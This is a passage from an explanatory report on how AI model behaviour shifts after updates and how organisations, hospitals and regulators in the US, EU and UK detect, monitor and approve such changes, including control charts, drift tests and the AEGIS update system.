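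The most direct protection is to use a fixed version of a model. Facchini examined documents from six companies, four of which offer fixed versions. These prevent planned replacements, but answers can still change, as GPT-4.1's did under a dated name. Of the four companies, only Anthropic promises without restriction that a fixed model will stay the same, and even its promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. Fixed versions are also little help to people who use a model through a product like Coteach, because the product's maker chooses the model.

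Providers eventually retire fixed versions too. OpenAI and Mistral, a French developer, say they give six months' notice for generally available models, but each gave three months for its model in Facchini's study. Anthropic says it gives 60 days, and Google states no minimum for stable models. These periods appear in documentation that the companies can edit, and none of their contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same. An organisation that runs a downloadable model on its own computers avoids this problem, but it has to maintain the system and misses improvements until it installs them.

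Facchini recommends that organisations record which model answered each request and retest whenever the provider announces a change. They should also keep the exact prompts and scoring rules, since otherwise a change in the test can look like a change in the model. Recording the model's name is useful but, judging by the Claude result, not enough.

### A personal set of test questions

An individual can do something similar with questions from their own work whose answers they know. The test by Fox and colleagues was in effect a small set of such questions. Its results suggest recording the outcome for each question as well as the total, because the total alone would not have shown what happened to Gemini.

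Asking each question several times helps distinguish a change in the model from ordinary randomness. If the old version answered a question correctly ten times out of ten and the new one fails ten times out of ten, the model's behaviour on that question has almost certainly changed. But this result doesn't show how many other questions the change affects.

Detecting a moderate overall decline takes more questions than most people will want to write. If gains and losses are equally likely, six changed answers will all go the same way only one time in 32, so six losses and no gains would be fairly convincing evidence of a decline. But if an update turns one answer in ten from right to wrong and improves none, a test of 60 questions would show six or more losses only a little over half the time. A smaller test can still catch a severe failure on a task the user cares about.

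The set should include questions that the model currently gets wrong, so that it can reveal improvement as well as decline. The user should also keep the questions private. Opus 5 improved much less on the private Witness puzzles than on ARC-AGI-3, whose format was public while Anthropic was developing the model.

When a test shows a decline, the user may be able to reverse it without changing models. Fox and colleagues repeated their second test with eight worked examples in the prompt. Coteach's score rose from six back to nine, and Gemini's from seven to eight. The researchers conclude that better prompts can make up for a decline, but the numbers are small, and they had also changed the format of the uploaded documents. Coteach's nine correct answers were not the same nine as at the start, so a teacher would still have had to check which tasks it now got right.

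## Monitoring and approval rules for medical AI that changes

A single clinician learns too few outcomes to notice most changes in a model's accuracy. In the earlier example of an AI whose accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, the user needed about 38 checked cases to be fairly sure of the fall. A doctor who learns one outcome a week would take about nine months to collect that many, but a hospital with 40 such doctors could do it in a week. A hospital can also count the patients who got no alert, whom no individual has reason to follow up. Harvey (2026) points out in *Sharp focus* that without such counts, a model's decline can go unnoticed for months.

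Pooling records does not solve everything, because clinicians act on the predictions and so change the outcomes that the hospital is counting.

### When treatment hides the answer

Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 60% risk of a complication, and 60 of them would have it without treatment. Doctors believe the model and treat 80 of the patients with a drug that halves the risk. The hospital then records 36 complications, 24 among treated patients and 12 among the rest. It would also record 36 if the true risk were 36% and doctors had ignored the model, so it can't tell from the total alone whether the model was accurate or whether doctors acted on it.

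Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, looked for ways to monitor a model when treatment alters the outcomes it predicts. Four of the six researchers worked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Counting only patients who received standard care avoids the problem, but these are mostly patients whom the model rated as low-risk, and the mix changes as doctors come to trust the model more or less. An overall measure such as the AUROC can therefore rise or fall when only the doctors' behaviour has changed.

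Feng and colleagues instead compare untreated patients who have the same score. If the model gives a group of them a 20% risk, about 20% should have the complication. They prove that this comparison can detect a change in the model's reliability if either of two conditions holds:

- **Doctors use no hidden information.** Among patients with the same score, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. Doctors may also use other facts, such as a blood test, if the monitoring takes them into account. Their trust in the model can then rise or fall without spoiling the comparison.
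- **Doctors use hidden information in a constant way.** Suppose they can spot some of the sicker patients by eye and treat them, so that untreated patients with a 20% score have a true risk of only 15%. If that gap of five points never changes, a rise from 15% to 25% among untreated patients still reveals a rise of ten points among all patients with that score.

The second condition fails if doctors begin to rely more on their own observations when they suspect that the model has got worse. In a simulation designed so that this reaction masked the decline, the chance of detecting the decline dropped by 30% when both happened at once. Feng and colleagues think such exact timing is unlikely, because doctors would have to know when the model changed. Still, doctors whose trust closely follows the model's accuracy over time (temporal specificity) protect their patients but can make a decline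 harder for the hospital to confirm.

### How trust delays detection

To raise an alarm, the researchers use a control chart, a method that factories use to notice when a machine starts turning out faulty parts. A simple version adds up the differences between outcomes and predictions:

C(t) = max over s of |(y_s − p_s) + … + (y_t − p_t)|

where y is 1 if an untreated patient had the complication and 0 if not, p is the predicted risk, and t is the latest patient. The software tries every starting point s, because nobody knows when a change might have begun. If each patient has a predicted risk of 10%, a complication adds 0.9 to the sum and its absence subtracts 0.1. When the predictions are right, these cancel out over time. If the true risk doubles to 20%, the sum grows by about ten for every 100 patients, while luck alone would typically move it by about three.

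The alarm goes off when C crosses a control limit. Feng and colleagues simulate how the chart would behave if nothing had changed, then set the limit so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period is a chosen value, such as 10%.

They then simulated three kinds of doctor. The first ignored the model when deciding whom to treat. The second treated patients in proportion to their predicted risk, so a patient with a 70% predicted risk had a 70% chance of treatment. The third over-trusted the model, treating nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below that.

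When patients' true risks shifted most among both low-risk and high-risk patients, trust made little difference and may even have sped up detection, because many low-risk patients went untreated and their outcomes revealed the change. When the risks shifted most among the highest-risk patients only, trust delayed detection substantially, because doctors treated most of the patients whose outcomes would have revealed the problem. To observe 100 untreated outcomes among high-risk patients, a hospital needs 2,000 such patients if doctors leave only 5% of them untreated, but 200 if doctors treat half of all patients whatever their score.

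This simulation assumed that treatment is a clear yes-or-no choice and that outcomes are known at once, neither of which is generally true of sepsis. But it does mean that a hospital can't assume the model is working well for high-risk patients just because the monitoring chart shows no alarm, if doctors follow the model almost every time. Feng and colleagues mention two remedies proposed by others. Hospitals could warn staff against over-reliance or, where ethical, withhold the model's advice for some randomly chosen patients. The second would give much better evidence, but the withheld advice may be good.

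In the simulations, retraining the model also delayed monitoring alarms. After a small shift, the chart raised an alarm less than half the time, because retraining had often corrected the model first. After a large shift, the typical alarm came 80 patients later, because the updates partly hid the error before they had fixed it.

Feng and colleagues also tried the chart on records of 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco, with a model that predicts nausea after an operation. Monitoring of the unchanging version began in December 2019 and raised an alarm in late 2020, though the chart suggested that the shift had begun in May. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed who had surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' health. The chart could not show which of these was responsible, so staff would still have had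 to investigate. A version that retrained after every ten patients triggered no alarm, but even that version ranked patients poorly, with an AUROC of 0.63.

The nurses' complaints at Michigan led to a pause within weeks, while this chart took months. But the chart can detect changes that nobody would complain about.

### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Monitoring usually begins with the model's inputs because outcomes arrive late and treatment distorts them. Software can compare this month's patients with earlier ones as soon as their records arrive. This reveals a new scanner or an older group of patients, but it misses concept shift and can flag harmless changes, as the familiarity scores for single cases do.

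A monitoring team can check the model's outputs just as quickly. A rise in the share of patients with alerts, like the one at the German community hospital, is a reason to investigate. Outcomes are the only direct evidence of accuracy, so the team has to collect at least some of them, preferably from both patients with alerts and patients without. It also has to repeat the checks for each patient group.

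A common way to compare inputs is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For one input, such as temperature, it calculates

D = max over x of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

where F(x) is the share of patients whose reading is x or lower. If 60% of earlier patients but only 40% of new ones had a temperature of 37 °C or lower, D is at least 0.2. Whether that is more than chance would explain depends on the number of patients. It also depends on how many inputs the software tests. With 34 inputs and an ordinary 5% error rate, one or two would appear to have changed in almost every batch. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests.

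### AEGIS as a worked case

Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), based mainly at Karolinska Institutet, a medical university in Sweden, built such checks into AEGIS, a system for deciding when a manufacturer should release an update. Each time new data arrive, AEGIS retrains the model and separately assesses whether the new version is fit for release and whether the version already in use is still safe.

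For the new version, AEGIS works through a list of rules and stops at the first that applies. In the sepsis test, these were:

- **Reject** if the new version catches less than 65% of sepsis cases.
- **Send for clinical review** if it catches less than 66%, correctly clears less than 60% of patients without sepsis, or catches noticeably fewer cases than the original version, with a tolerance of 1.5 percentage points.
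- **Approve with conditions** if the new data have drifted moderately, meaning a drift score between 0.30 and 0.70.
- **Approve** otherwise.

The reported drift scores match the share of the 34 monitored inputs that have changed significantly, so 14 changed inputs give a score of 0.41. A separate alarm for the version in use went off when the score was above 0.90 and that version failed on the new data.

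Afdideh and colleagues tested AEGIS on public intensive care records. They used real data for the first updates, then created problems to see whether it would reach every kind of decision.

| Version | New data | Sepsis cases caught | Drift score | Decision on new version | Alarm about version in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Same hospital | 72–75% | 0 | Approve | No |
| 6 | A second hospital | 81% | 0.41 | Approve with conditions | No |
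| 7 | Clean, but training data contaminated | 70.2% | 0 | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 patients with extreme readings | 69.7% | 1.00 | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | Clean | 82% | 0.03 | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 43% | 1.00 | Reject | Yes |

The last version missed more than half of the sepsis cases, but its AUROC was 0.912, only slightly below the original's 0.922. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have seen almost nothing wrong.

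The approval of version 8 is harder to defend. It caught slightly fewer cases than version 7, yet AEGIS approved it and sent version 7 for review. Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge that simpler rules without the parallel alarm would have sent version 8 for review too. They argue that a risk to the version in use strengthens the case for releasing a new one. That is reasonable if the new version performs better on the changed data, but AEGIS approved version 8 based on a fixed set of test patients, which could not show this.

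The researchers had created these problems themselves, so they also tested the drift score on real differences between the two hospitals. They drew 100 batches of patients from each hospital, at several batch sizes.

| Patients per batch | Batches from the second hospital flagged | Batches from the same hospital flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 11% | 0% |
| 500 | 100% | 0% |

Even with batches of 100, the second hospital's scores were always higher than the first's, but they stayed below the threshold of 0.30. A lower threshold would have caught the difference sooner, at some risk of false alarms elsewhere. At the chosen threshold, a hospital would need around 500 patients for each check. To apply the same check to a group that makes up one patient in 20, it would need about 10,000 patients in total.

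AEGIS also compared accuracy by age and sex. The share of sepsis cases caught differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. The researchers call this difference small, and it did not affect any decision. A hospital might not consider it small, since it could mean 12 more missed cases per 100 septic patients in the group with the lower detection rate. All the thresholds were illustrative, and a manufacturer would have to justify its own.

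A second test used a model that outlines brain tumours on scans, with real differences between patients scanned before and after treatment. The score measures how much the model's outline overlaps with an expert's, where 1 is perfect. Version 7 scored 0.742 on the fixed test scans. AEGIS rejected all five later versions because they scored lower on those scans, although they did well on newly arriving ones. Version 11, for example, scored only 0.707 on the fixed set but 0.931 on the new scans, compared with 0.892 for version 7 on its own new batch.

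That rejection was right if the hospital's future patients resemble those in the fixed test set, because it prevented a decline in performance. But if the patient population has permanently changed, the fixed set keeps users on a version suited to earlier patients. A manufacturer therefore has to review the test set as well as the model, without changing the set merely to make an update pass.

AEGIS does not directly detect concept shift, and it assumes that experts have labelled the new data correctly. The sepsis test used measurements from each patient's whole stay in intensive care, so it did not predict sepsis in advance as a real alert must. The researchers did not measure how much staff time the system would take. They describe it as a proof of concept, and nobody has yet shown that it makes patients safer.

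### United States: approving changes in advance

Medical AI on the market is usually locked, meaning it does not learn from new patients unless the manufacturer issues an update. Afdideh and colleagues report that by June 2026 the FDA had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use machine learning. If every update needed a new application, manufacturers would have a reason to leave old versions in place.

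The FDA lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews together with the device. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effect they could have. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time. A plan for a sepsis model might allow retraining on recent patients, provided that the new version catches at least as many cases as the old one on an agreed test. The guidance is not legally binding, and changes outside the plan may still need a new application.

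The FDA receives the detailed methods and test results, while clinicians mainly see the labelling. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) lists labelling among the subjects the guidance covers. Clinicians can learn from a label that the device has changed and how accurate it now is overall. Unless the plan requires it, nobody has to tell them which cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Ferrario and Hatherley propose a banner triggered by a set threshold, which would fill part of that gap.

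The FDA's reporting system is weaker at detecting a decline in accuracy that no update caused, because it collects reports of individual incidents and a gradual decline does not count as one. If the share of tumours missed rises from 8% to 11%, doctors can report individual misses, but no single report would show the rise. Babic and colleagues, cited by Afdideh and colleagues, reviewed 943 reports on 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and judged the system inadequate for assessing whether such devices are safe and effective.

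From January 2025, a separate federal rule known as HTI-1 required developers of certified patient-record software to let users see information about the predictive tools they supply, including each tool's training data, validity and fairness tests. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing these requirements as part of a deregulation package. Without them, a hospital that wanted to compare its patients with the training population would need the supplier's agreement to get the information.

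### European Union: two sets of rules

Medical AI in the EU comes under both medical device law and the AI Act. Device law already requires manufacturers to collect and evaluate data after a product goes on sale. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) explains that the plan for doing so is part of the technical documentation, which manufacturers keep for regulators and assessors. This documentation is not written for nurses or doctors.

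The AI Act requires a new assessment when a manufacturer substantially modifies a high-risk system. For systems that keep learning, it exempts changes that the manufacturer specified and documented at the first assessment. This exemption resembles the American plan, but Afdideh and colleagues note that the EU has no equivalent approval route and that the meaning of "substantial modification" remains unclear. Manufacturers need to know, for example, whether the term covers an update that moves errors from younger patients to older ones without changing overall accuracy.

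The Act gives users more information and control than device law does. Instructions must describe the system's accuracy, known risks and planned changes, and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. The manufacturer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, avoid relying on it automatically, and override or stop it. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority, and must tell the manufacturer about serious problems. Manufacturers must also run a monitoring plan throughout the system's life.

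These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 set their start date at 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as August 2028. Their scope is also still under discussion. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the Commission has consulted on guidelines for classifying systems as high-risk, and that an industry group is worried about devices that combine AI with ordinary fixed rules.

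Users may not know that a product contains AI. Newsbeast describes a 2026 study of 1,546 software entries in the EU's medical device database. The researchers found documented AI functions in 386 products, but the database indicated this for only 28 of them.

### United Kingdom: supervised use before full approval

The UK has gone furthest in proposing to authorise devices in stages, but has not yet changed the law. In September 2026, an independent commission set up by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published 44 recommendations. New AI models could start with a limited authorisation, and hospitals would use them under close supervision until the models had been shown to work safely in practice (MHRA, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026).

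A supervised trial stage could reveal local problems before a device comes into wide use. But HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that these trials might take place with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI. A model that does well in a well-staffed hospital with good records may do worse in one with fewer staff and poorer records. Close supervision also makes it more likely that someone will catch the model's errors, and that protection may disappear when the trial ends.

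The commission also wants continuous monitoring, ways for manufacturers to report declining performance, and stronger enforcement. The public would be able to look up safety information about particular devices. Contracts would state what the manufacturer and the hospital each have to do, so that frontline staff do not carry the whole burden after a device arrives. According to Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026), manufacturers may also have to provide model cards and "dynamic labelling". A label that changed with the device could help users much more than one written at approval, if it gave the device's accuracy for the patients they treat.

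The government accepted all the recommendations on 6 October, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) reports that the MHRA planned to publish draft guidance on predetermined change control plans by December 2026 and a detailed timetable by spring 2027. British clinicians have no new right to any of this information until new rules follow.

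| Rule | What stays with the manufacturer or regulator | What reaches the person using the tool |
|---|---|---|
| US change control plan | Test methods, limits on changes, detailed results | Labelling |
| US health-record rule (removal proposed) | Underlying data and records | Facts about training data, validity and fairness |
| EU device law | Surveillance plan and technical documentation | Instructions and safety notices |
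| EU AI Act (not yet applied to devices) | Monitoring plan and assessment of changes | Accuracy, known limits, planned changes, means to override |
| UK recommendations (not yet law) | Change plans and performance reports | Possibly model cards, updated labels and searchable safety information |

### Whether hospitals monitor, and ECRI's plan

Most of these rules depend on hospitals to notice problems or supply data, but many do little checking. Nong and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals and found that 61% of those using predictive models had evaluated the models' accuracy on local data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. These figures probably overstate regular monitoring, since a hospital that tested a model only once, before switching it on, could also answer yes.

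The FDA has been asking organisations how they evaluate AI devices in use. On 18 November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, the head of ECRI, an American nonprofit that works on the safety of medical technology, announced an FDA contract to help develop a method for this. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part and wants to measure how devices perform over time where clinicians use them. Schabacker gave no timetable or budget and named no hospitals.

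ECRI has also begun receiving reports about AI through its existing network for reporting device problems. The network may pick up striking failures quickly, but like the FDA's database, it depends on clinicians noticing the problem. Regular measurement under the new contract could find slower declines if participating hospitals collect outcomes in a comparable way.

Schabacker also wants suppliers to provide something like a nutrition label that describes the patients in their training and test data. This would meet part of the need that Dutch clinicians described. A hospital could use the label to decide which patient groups to test the AI on locally, but the label would not reveal a decline in accuracy after purchase.

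Schabacker also doubts that human review protects patients merely because a procedure requires it. A radiologist may approve an AI-read X-ray after a glance, and the hospital will not know how often such glances catch a serious error unless it checks. He advises hospitals to decide before installing a tool who can override it for one patient, who can switch it off for a whole unit, and who decides when it is safe to turn back on.
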